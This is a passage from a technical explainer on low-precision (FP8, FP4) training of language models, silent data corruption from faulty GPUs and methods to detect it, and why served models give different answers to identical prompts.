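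NVIDIA's recipe counters this in several ways. It scales the weights in 16-by-16 squares so that each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. Otherwise, a weight could fall into a different block in each pass and round differently, because the forward pass reads the weight table by rows and the backward pass reads it by columns. For gradients, the recipe uses *stochastic rounding*. A scaled gradient of 0.1 lies between the levels 0 and 0.5, and ordinary rounding always turns it into 0. Stochastic rounding picks 0.5 one time in five, so the average is still 0.1.

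A *Hadamard transform* spreads outliers out by mixing the numbers in a block. It turns the values 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which share a scale easily. If the software transforms both inputs of a multiplication in the same way, the transforms cancel in the product. NVIDIA uses the transform only for the weight gradients, with randomly flipped signs. The recipe keeps about 15% of the linear layers, mostly the last ones, in BF16, because training diverged when every linear layer ran in 4 bits.

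These measures do not carry over to every setting. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD chips and counted the tokens needed to reach a fixed perplexity. With all three multiplications in MXFP4, the model needed 26–27% more tokens than with FP8. It did not reach the target when they added stochastic rounding or a Hadamard transform with random signs, while a fixed Hadamard transform cut the extra tokens to 8–9%. NVIDIA had found stochastic rounding essential and random signs helpful, but with NVFP4 and a different, 12-billion-weight model.

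### The Kempner Institute's diverging runs

The broadest evidence that such training can fail comes from Harvard's Kempner Institute. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion weights, on up to 35 billion tokens. They used a software library to emulate two 8-bit and two 6-bit element types in blocks of 32, applied these formats to weights and activations in both the forward and backward passes, and compared the results with a BF16 baseline.

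The plotted BF16 runs converged smoothly. Some runs broke down in every low-precision combination, mostly those of larger models that trained for longer. In these runs, the loss jumped suddenly and never recovered, but the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) had already been growing for some time.

To find the cause, they built a small network without attention that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and trained it in FP32 and in microscaling formats from the same starting weights on the same data. At a learning rate of 0.001, runs became unstable in every format, including FP32. At 0.0005, two FP32 runs and six FP8 runs became unstable, and most of that difference is presumably due to rounding. In one MXFP8 run, the gradient eventually differed from the FP32 gradient by about twice the size of the FP32 gradient and no longer pointed in a similar direction, and the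 loss diverged. The weights of the MXFP8 and FP32 networks had also drifted apart by then, so rounding in that step explains only part of the difference between the gradients.

Su and colleagues trace much of the error to normalization layers, which multiply each rescaled entry by a learned weight, usually close to 1. Their example block contains weights from 0.884 to 0.904. Their algorithm takes the largest power of two not above the block's maximum, here 0.5, and divides it by 256, which gives a scale of 1/512 (they print 1/256). The scaled weights run from 452 to 463. All exceed 448, the largest E4M3 value, so they all become 448 and convert back to 0.875, which erases the differences between them.

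Doubling the scale did not prevent the divergence, and the example suggests why. At a scale of 1/256, the same weights become values between 226 and 231. These are no longer clipped, but E4M3 has only three mantissa bits, so they all round to 224, and 224/256 is again 0.875.

They then tried to rescue a network that was stable in FP32 but diverged in MXFP8 at about step 5,090. Switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Leaving the normalization weights unquantized also only delayed it, so quantizing those weights cannot be the whole cause. In a blog post of the same title, Anand and Su (2025), two members of the team, suggest that the accumulated error had become irreversible.

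Two remedies worked better when applied from the start: keeping activations in BF16 and quantizing only the forward pass. Each cut the number of diverging runs in a sweep of small networks from six to two. Su and colleagues applied both remedies to language models. The table shows validation loss for seven models with 160 to 540 million weights, compared with BF16 losses of 0.686 to 0.710.

| Weights | Activations | Backward pass | Loss minus BF16 loss |
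|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 (E4M3) | BF16 | quantized | −0.002 to 0 |
| MXFP8 (E5M2) | BF16 | quantized | −0.001 to 0.112 |
| MXFP8 (E4M3) | MXFP8 (E4M3) | not quantized | −0.001 to 0.005 |
| MXFP8 (E5M2) | MXFP8 (E5M2) | not quantized | 0.004 to 0.057 |

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Low-Precision Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, a 2026 journal paper, reports that E4M3 weights with BF16 activations matched the baseline. E5M2 weights with BF16 activations finished about 15% worse on three of the seven models, although the same pairing mostly stayed within 0.01 of BF16 at other training budgets. The main cause of instability it identifies, low-precision normalization, matters less for large production runs, which usually leave normalization in BF16 or FP32.

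### Large runs that succeeded

According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open model had used FP8 training before DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its engineers gave each group of 128 activations, and each 128-by-128 square of weights, its own scale. They also moved partial sums into FP32 registers at regular intervals, as Kübler and colleagues did on Hopper GPUs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists embeddings, normalization, attention and the output layer among the parts kept in higher precision. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites DeepSeek's custom kernels as a sign that earlier FP8 recipes were not stable enough to be economical. DeepSeek compared its FP8 training with BF16 on two smaller models, as described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

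NVIDIA followed in 2025 with a 12-billion-weight model trained in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) extended the recipe to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights trained on 20 trillion. In both models, NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network and the attention projections out of NVFP4. In October 2026, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* and trained two models on a trillion tokens each.

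| Model | Format | Compared with | Training or validation loss above the comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, 16 and 230 billion weights | FP8 | BF16 | under 0.25% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| 12 billion weights | NVFP4 | FP8 | under 1%, about 1.5% at the end | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion weights | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
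| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion weights | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 8 billion weights, combined recipe | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, combined recipe | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion weights | NVFP4 | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The 12-billion-weight model was compared only with an FP8 control, so its gap from BF16 is unknown. On NVIDIA's 8-billion-weight model, MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's, one percentage point worse than NVFP4, and needed 36% more tokens, and so more computing time, to catch up. The effect on test scores is less clear. The 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, against 62.62% for its FP8 control. On coding it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA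 suspects is noise.

### Visible divergence

A training run can fail visibly, with a rising loss. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of this open model switched its 8-billion-weight version to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, then the loss rose substantially and they switched back. Agrusa and colleagues saw an 8-billion-weight model diverge when they ran all its linear layers in NVFP4, also after more than 300 billion tokens, so a trial of 100 billion tokens would have missed both failures.

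Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss diverged after about 8 trillion tokens because of a change in gradient accumulation, not because of the 4-bit arithmetic. To speed up communication, the engineers had begun accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Ultra also has two extra blocks that predict tokens further ahead, and each contributes to the output layer's gradient with a weight of only 0.05. BF16 rounded most of that contribution away when adding it to the much larger main gradient. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 accumulation fixed the problem.

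### Quiet loss and the control run

Other runs finish normally but with a slightly higher loss than they should. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports 8-billion-weight runs that ended at a loss of 2.265 in BF16 and 2.347 with the standard NVFP4 recipe, which is 3.6% higher. The NVFP4 loss fell smoothly, and its final gradient norm was lower than that of BF16, so neither revealed the problem. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a run with FP8 attention and 4-bit attention projections was "stable and descending" but finished at 2.361, against 2.310 for BF16.

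Nobody could have spotted these gaps from the low-precision run alone, because the loss has no correct value to reach. It depends on the data, the model's size and the learning rate, and it shifts whenever the data mix changes. Someone looking at 2.347 can't know that 2.265 was attainable without a *control run* with the same model, data and settings in BF16. Plotting the two curves together is not always enough. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) calls its FP8 and BF16 curves nearly indistinguishable over 200 billion tokens, but a gap of a few tenths of a percent would be hard to see on such a plot.

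The control also has to run long enough. In *Delta-Matching* (2026), a study of FP8 attention, one variant's loss took about 19,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, to exceed that of its higher-precision control by 0.01. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of NVFP4 recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. They also trained one recipe three times and found that the final loss varied by only 0.03% to 0.06% between runs, while the gaps to BF16 were at least ten times larger.

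Comparing a low-precision model with a higher-precision control can reveal damage before it shows in the loss. During the training of Nemotron 3 Super, a growing share of weights had gradients of exactly zero, reaching 7% by the end. The cause was not clear from that figure alone. In a comparison using the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, the NVFP4 copy had about three times as many zero gradients as the BF16 copy after a trillion tokens. Switching the NVFP4 copy back to BF16 returned the count to normal, which points to underflow in the 4-bit format.

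A full BF16 control at least doubles the number of runs and removes the saving that motivated 4-bit training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA instead saved the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The figure of under 0.4% comes from these branches. Because they started from weights trained in 4-bit, they may understate the gap to a model trained in BF16 throughout. In two of the three branches, the gap was still slightly wider at the end than at the start.

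The same weakness affects the one divergence in Ultra that NVIDIA could not explain, at about 16 trillion tokens. A BF16 continuation diverged as well, but the earlier 4-bit training could still be the cause, because in the Kempner experiment switching to FP32 shortly before the collapse did not prevent it. NVIDIA got past the problem by returning to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate early and ending the run at 20 trillion.

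## Faulty chips and silent data corruption in training

The errors described so far come from chips that work as designed. A defective chip can return a number that no rounding rule would produce, and the program keeps using that number because it has no other result to check it against.

### How a chip returns a wrong number

GPU memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the chip repair one flipped bit and detect two. These codes protect stored numbers but not the circuits that multiply and add, so a wrong product looks like any other number.

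Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU from ByteDance's clusters. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the chip occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When they trained a small language model 50 times on that GPU with identical settings, the loss went wrong in only one run. On another GPU, they traced the errors to a single execution unit, whose matrix circuits got some products wrong while its vector circuits computed the same products correctly.

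Standard monitoring does not reveal a chip that silently corrupts data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that clock speeds, temperatures and error-correction counts looked the same as on healthy ones. They also tested several number formats on four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, but three failed in FP32 and three in 64-bit arithmetic, perhaps because circuits for longer formats are larger and have more parts that can fail. The sample is small, but the pattern matters for mixed-precision training, which runs the numerically sensitive steps in FP32.

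Many of these defects develop with use. Only a quarter of the faults in the ByteDance study appeared in pre-deployment tests, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. According to the chip vendor's analysis, sustained heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

Consumer devices may have similar faults. A language model produced garbage on one iPhone 16 Pro Max because its tensor values were wrong by an order of magnitude, while the same code ran correctly on an iPhone 15 Pro and a MacBook Pro. The owner suspected a hardware defect, and the code later worked on an iPhone 17 Pro Max too, but nobody has ruled out a fault in the software between the program and the chip.

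### Why large runs meet more faults

Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. If one device in a thousand is defective, and defects are independent, the chance that a run on N devices includes at least one defective device is 1 − 0.999^N. That is 0.8% for eight GPUs and 63% for a thousand. A run on 16,384 GPUs would include about 16 defective ones on average if nobody screened them first.

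Three operators have published rates for language-model training.

| Operator | Training | Reported events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, report of 2023 | one every week or two | not known |
| Meta | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 6 interruptions | 3.5 million |
| ByteDance | 35 million GPU-hours, published July 2026 | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs | 1.9 million |

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* cites the Google and Meta counts, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives the size of the Llama 3 run. At ByteDance's rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have a fault about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. Meta's figure is probably too low because it covers only faults that interrupted the run. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. Lei and colleagues found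 the rest because they were checking the arithmetic as it ran.

### One wrong number through a training step

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In BF16, flipping the last mantissa bit changes a number by less than 1%. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Flipping exponent bit 3 of 0.001 gives about 0.26, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about 3.4 × 10³⁵.

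If the wrong number is an activation, the later layers limit the damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the multiplication that appears to compute attention scores and saw scores of up to 3 × 10²⁰. A score that large puts nearly all the attention on one token. Softmax still returns probabilities between 0 and 1, so the error can redirect attention, but its size does not carry over to later layers. The final loss of these runs stayed close to normal.

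A wrong number in the backward pass makes a gradient wrong. Large runs split each batch among many machines, which compute gradients separately and then average them. Averaging divides the error by the number of machines, but an error of 3.4 × 10³⁵ averaged over 1,000 machines is still 3.4 × 10³². Every machine then applies the same wrong average, so their copies of the weights stay identical and comparing them does not reveal the error.

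Most training software clips the gradient before the update. If its norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the software multiplies every entry by the limit divided by the norm. When one corrupted entry dominates the norm, clipping reduces that entry to about the limit and shrinks all the others almost to zero. If an entry is above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, its square is too large for FP32, so the norm becomes infinite and the scaling factor becomes zero. The step then discards the gradients from every machine, and only momentum from earlier steps moves the weights.

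Adam can prolong the damage because it scales each update using running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v). Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 0.001, and a fault causes a single gradient of 1 after clipping. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, m rises to 0.1 and the square root of v to 0.03. The weight moves about three times as far as usual in that step and too far for several more. After that, v is still far too large for the true gradient, so a thousand steps later the weight's updates are only about a twentieth of their normal size. Without clipping, a large enough gradient makes v infinite, and the affected weights stop learning permanently. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely in this way.

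### What real faulty machines did to training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Jeffrey Ma and three Amazon researchers, compares 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent data corruption with 15 healthy ones. The compiler fixed the order of all operations, and every healthy machine produced identical bits, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

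The first experiment compared the outputs of single attention and feed-forward blocks on faulty and healthy machines. After each block, the healthy machine's results replaced the faulty machine's so that errors could not build up. Three of the faulty machines made no errors under these conditions. On the worst machine, 2.9% of attention outputs were wrong, while several others got only a few values in a billion wrong. The errors came in bursts, and at one point the wrong values on one machine were off by an average of about 1,000 times the correct value.

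In the next comparison, they let errors accumulate through a whole optimizer step and then reset only the weights. The gradient errors were modest, reaching 5.1% of the size of the true gradient in the worst step on the worst machine.

Finally, Ma and colleagues trained without any correction. The pretraining loss on every faulty machine was practically the same as on a healthy one, but the weights drifted apart. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps before it began to drift. Machines with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds, so Ma and colleagues think a fault only starts the drift, and the training dynamics then drive the weights further apart.

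Fine-tuning the open model Mistral 7B on question-answering tasks gave less reassuring results. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and the models from almost all the faulty machines scored within a point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than the answers from a second healthy run with reshuffled data did. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of the run, and the finished model got every question wrong. In other runs, the loss spiked earlier and recovered.

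The ruined model came from a machine that made few errors. In the block comparison, that machine got about two attention values in a billion wrong, and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. The machine with the most errors produced a model that scored 90.6%. The timing of a fault and the state of the training matter, and a follow-up study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, likewise found that the impact tracked the stability of the training.

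### Large errors and lasting errors

Real faults occur at unpredictable times and places, so other researchers create them deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions while training small LLaMA-type models on one GPU. With a fault in one of every ten steps, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss after 1,000 steps, and nearly all of the damage came from faults in the backward pass. The gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped to between 10² and 10¹⁹ or to infinity. They concluded that faults do harm when they cause an unusually large weight update.

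In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the forward pass. They trained two models, one with 135 million weights and one with 124 million, and in 1% of steps they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component. For each component, they recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end of the run.

Faults in the value vectors and feed-forward layers caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but these faded as training continued. Faults in the query and key vectors barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Softmax masks the size of such an error, but the model still learns from the wrong tokens, and its weights adapt to them. Faults in the outputs of normalization layers also caused lasting damage.

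Part of the disagreement may come from how finely each group measured. Altenbernd and colleagues judged damage against the spread of 0.006 among ten healthy runs with different random starts. Xia and colleagues judged it against differences between repeated healthy runs of the same training, which were below 0.0005 at the end. Damage that was obvious in the second comparison could have been too small to detect in the first. The groups also injected different faults. Altenbernd and colleagues repeatedly flipped one chosen bit in the multiplications done by one small part of the GPU, whereas Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers.

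The two groups agree that, in the backward pass, whether a bit flip enlarges the gradient matters much more than which component the fault occurs in. In the forward pass, the immediate size of an error poorly predicts lasting harm. The ruined Mistral model supports this, although nobody found where in the model its fault occurred.

### Detecting a fault during training

The detection methods differ mainly in what they compare, and each one has a different blind spot.

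| Method | What it compares | Extra training time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | size of the weight update, step by step | about 1% | faults that do not raise the gradient norm |
| Xia and colleagues | queries and keys computed twice; activation sizes across machines | 1.65% to 6.76% | 14% to 59% of forward-pass faults |
| Lei and colleagues | repeated computations and checksums | 0.86% | unsampled operations and those outside the main layers |
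| Zheng and colleagues | two halves of the cluster on the same data | under 4% while replaying | faults that nobody has noticed |

**Size of the update.** Altenbernd and colleagues compute the average update size for each group of weights and take the largest. They raise an alarm when this figure changes by more than

μ / (α × √ΔG)

between two steps. Here μ is the normal change, measured early in training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and α is a sensitivity setting, 0.05 in their main tests. An infinite or NaN norm also triggers the alarm. If the norm has not risen, ΔG is zero and the threshold is infinite, so no change in the update can trigger it.

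After an alarm, the software recomputes the last step. In a test of this method, three models were trained for 10,000 steps with a fault every 100 steps on average. Each fault lasted one to five steps.

| Model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

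Without recomputation, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Recovery with recomputation looks complete partly because the researchers switched the faults off while recomputing. A real chip might fail again, though the ByteDance faults were intermittent enough that a second attempt would often succeed. The fault rate was also far higher than in practice. In a separate test with a fault in one step per thousand, the loss was the same as without faults.

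When Xia and colleagues tried this detector, it slowed training by 11% to 12% instead of 1%. A likely reason is that it adds a roughly fixed amount of time to each update. In Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, it added 0.07 seconds to steps that took 11.6 seconds on their largest model, and the same addition would be a much larger share of a shorter step. The detector also helped less against subtle faults. With only ten corrupted numbers per event in a one-billion-weight Llama model, it cut the final rise in the loss from 0.017 to 0.011.

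TrainSDC, the method of Xia and colleagues, computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the other forward computations, it measures how much each layer changes the size of its input and compares each machine's figure with the median of the others. In the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, as in FP16 loss scaling, so that some bit flips shrink a gradient instead of enlarging it. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²³ (about 10⁻⁷) has a 0 in exponent bit 4, so a flip there multiplies it by 65,536. After scaling, that bit is 1, and the same flip divides the number by 65,536. A flip in the top exponent bit remains dangerous, because that bit is 0 for every number below 2.

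In runs with a fault at nearly every step, 100,000 corrupted numbers per event made unprotected training diverge, while models protected by the combination ended with a perplexity only about 0.17 above normal. The combination still missed about 57% to 59% of faults in the forward pass with ten corrupted numbers per event, and 14% to 22% with 100,000. None of the misses were in the queries and keys. The largest group was in the attention scores and probabilities computed from them, and corrupting more numbers did not make these faults easier to catch. TrainSDC's second computation stops just before the scores, although softmax also hides errors there.

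Lei and colleagues use checksums to check matrix multiplication. If C is the product of matrices A and B, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, apart from rounding. Ma and colleagues had found that such checksums did not detect faults reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults lay outside the matrix circuits, but rounding may also be the reason. When Lei and colleagues added up BF16 outputs, rounding errors hid the injected faults. Computing the sums from the chip's FP32 accumulators, before the results were rounded to BF16, raised detection from zero to 98% for faults about as large as the typical FP32 checksum error.

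Attention has a similar rule. The softmax probabilities for each token add up to 1, so in the backward pass the gradient for the values must have the same column sums as the gradient that enters the attention step. A mismatch means there is an error in at least one of several linked computations.

Some checks add almost no computation because they compare values that training already computes twice. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. With deterministic kernels, the two results should match bit for bit, and a mismatch points to a faulty chip or a software bug. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and checksums found the other six.

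The method still missed one faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main layers. However, it detected all eight machines with known faults within ten runs each, while the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two. The comparison puts the vendor's tests at a disadvantage because those machines had already passed stress tests before joining the cluster. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that hardware tools detected 30% of their known defective GPUs.

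### Finding the faulty chip

A strange loss curve on a cluster of thousands of machines does not point to a faulty chip the way an alarm on one machine does. In one case from ByteDance, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model, and the loss spiked at different steps in at least six runs and behaved normally in others. In another case, a fault corrupted a count of tokens and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers sometimes spent weeks searching for software bugs before they suspected the hardware.

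ByteDance looks for the faulty chip by replaying the training on two halves of the cluster. Both halves process the same data from the same saved model, with every operation and every exchange of gradients in a fixed order, so their results match bit for bit if the GPUs are healthy. Comparing fingerprints at the points where data passes between groups of GPUs identifies the faulty group, and training can resume without it within an hour. A closer comparison then finds the individual GPU in less than another hour. The company has found 40 defective GPUs this way. However, the replay starts only after someone notices a problem, and in its tests the loss and gradient norm exposed only a quarter of the known defective GPUs.

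Monitoring training closely slows it down and can make a fault harder to detect. Fingerprinting the output of every kernel slowed training almost eightfold, and on two defective GPUs heavy monitoring lowered the error rate, presumably because it changed the timing of the work. Similarly, one of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors at every step when they synchronized only the weights, but very rarely when they compared every block. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't run their closest checks on the live job. They confirm a suspect GPU by replaying the exact computation that raised the alarm. They replay it many times because some of their defective GPUs failed in only one replay out of a hundred million.

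## Why a served model gives different answers to the same prompt

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt when its weights are unchanged and the chip is healthy. Random sampling varies the answers, but commercial services and open-source programs such as vLLM can return different text for a repeated request even at temperature 0. These differences come from rounding, but the rounding changes only if something else changes between the two requests.

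### Why thread timing does not explain it

One popular explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread adds its number to a shared total as it finishes, the order of addition varies, and so does the rounding. The GPU's *atomic add* instruction works this way. It includes every thread's number in the total but does not fix the order in which they are added.

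Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds. When there are many sums to compute, each core computes whole sums, so no partial results need combining. When a kernel does split one sum among several cores, it then adds the partial results in a fixed order. This is why Thinking Machines got the same bits every time when it repeated a matrix multiplication a thousand times. A server's forward pass is also repeatable if the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

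Thread timing can still affect the output after the forward pass. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five programs for running models and found a race between threads in one of them, LMDeploy. LMDeploy picks the highest logit with a parallel kernel, and when two logits tie exactly in FP16, no fixed rule determines which one it picks. This race needs an exact tie, so it explains only some of the differences.

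### How other users' requests change a sum

A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server. Batch size affects the order of addition because kernels divide their work according to the shape of the input. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores. The kernel may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order.

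In a format with three significant decimal digits, one core adding 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 at each step. If two cores add two numbers each, the first gets 1000 and the second gets 8, and their total of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

Thinking Machines showed the effect on a GPU by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, and each was the same in every run. The products summed in this test reach a million and mostly cancel, so the error is far larger than a model would normally produce. The batch size is effectively random to the person sending the request, so the rounding is too. Servers that use CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

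The order of addition in attention can also change when a server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses keys from the KV cache. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, with 80 keys in the cache and 48 new ones. Together, the keys fill four blocks. A kernel that handles cached and new keys separately needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones, so it adds the same 128 terms in a different order.

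### From a changed digit to a changed answer

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 answers diverged from one another later. Once two answers differ by a token, they can diverge further without any more rounding differences.

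The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, and the shift is how much a change of hardware moves that gap. A token can change only where the shift is larger than the margin. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures both on the same scale.

Most margins are wide, with a median of 4 to 19 depending on the model, but about 1% of tokens have a margin below 0.1 and roughly one in 10,000 has a margin below 0.001. In BF16, moving to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. If *p* is the chance that any one token flips, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

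1 − (1 − p)^L

At a typical density of near-ties, about 0.6% of tokens have a margin below 0.063. Only a shift that narrows the margin can flip the token, so p is about half that, or 0.3%. Over 1,000 tokens, the formula gives a 95% chance of a different answer. With FP32 arithmetic, the shift falls to around 0.00002 and the calculated chance to 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues' predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is close for such a simple model.

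The share of margins smaller than the shift is proportional to the size of the shift, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips. More precision makes flips rarer but does not eliminate them.

### GPU type and GPU count

Users who run a model themselves can fix the batch size, but often not the hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows how much the setups differed in accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and in the length of answers to the same question.

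| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Standard deviation of length in BF16, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The 9.15 is a standard deviation, so the best and worst of the twelve setups must have been at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The comparison of lengths also favours the two ordinary models, because they could write at most 2,048 tokens, while the reasoning models could write up to 32,768.

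Even so, rounding affects reasoning models more. They write longer answers, which gives rounding more chances to change a token, and their top two candidates for the next token are often nearly tied. In one example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. On MATH500, over 90% of the Qwen reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

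Four GPUs tended to produce more variation than two, and smaller batches more than larger ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines quotes one of their sentences as an example of a mistaken explanation. Their measurements don't depend on which explanation is right, because they varied the setup and recorded the results.

Cooper and colleagues tested three generations of NVIDIA GPU. In BF16, at least two GPU types gave different answers to 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. On a single GPU, changes in the batch altered at most 25% of answers. Changing the GPU type has a larger effect because NVIDIA's matrix library picks different kernels for each type, and because the chips' matrix circuits round in undocumented ways that change between generations. Even a multiplication labelled FP32 often runs on these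 circuits with its inputs cut to 10 mantissa bits, unless the programmer turns this off.

Some apparent hardware differences come from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The Llama 3.2 prompt template inserts the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the two GPUs received different prompts. This alone caused differences of up to 37.6% until they used a fixed date.

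### Prefix caching

An answer can also change because of *prefix caching*, even when load and hardware stay the same. Most serving programs store the keys and values they compute for a request and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This saves the most computation for agents, which send their whole growing transcript at every step.

Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, isolated the effect of prefix caching by sending requests one at a time, so that the batch size could not vary. The models worked through 80 multi-turn tasks that involved calling software tools. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability, in all ten combinations of program, model and weight format. With caching on, many tasks diverged from the uncached run. The table gives the share that diverged for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, a popular program for running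 compressed models.

| Weights | First experiment | Average over ten random task orders |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% |

The second column is the better evidence because Patodiya restarted the server for every run and controlled a second cache, described below. Near-ties between candidate tokens were only about 1.2 times as common with the cruder 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, but the shift caused by caching was 4.9 times as large.

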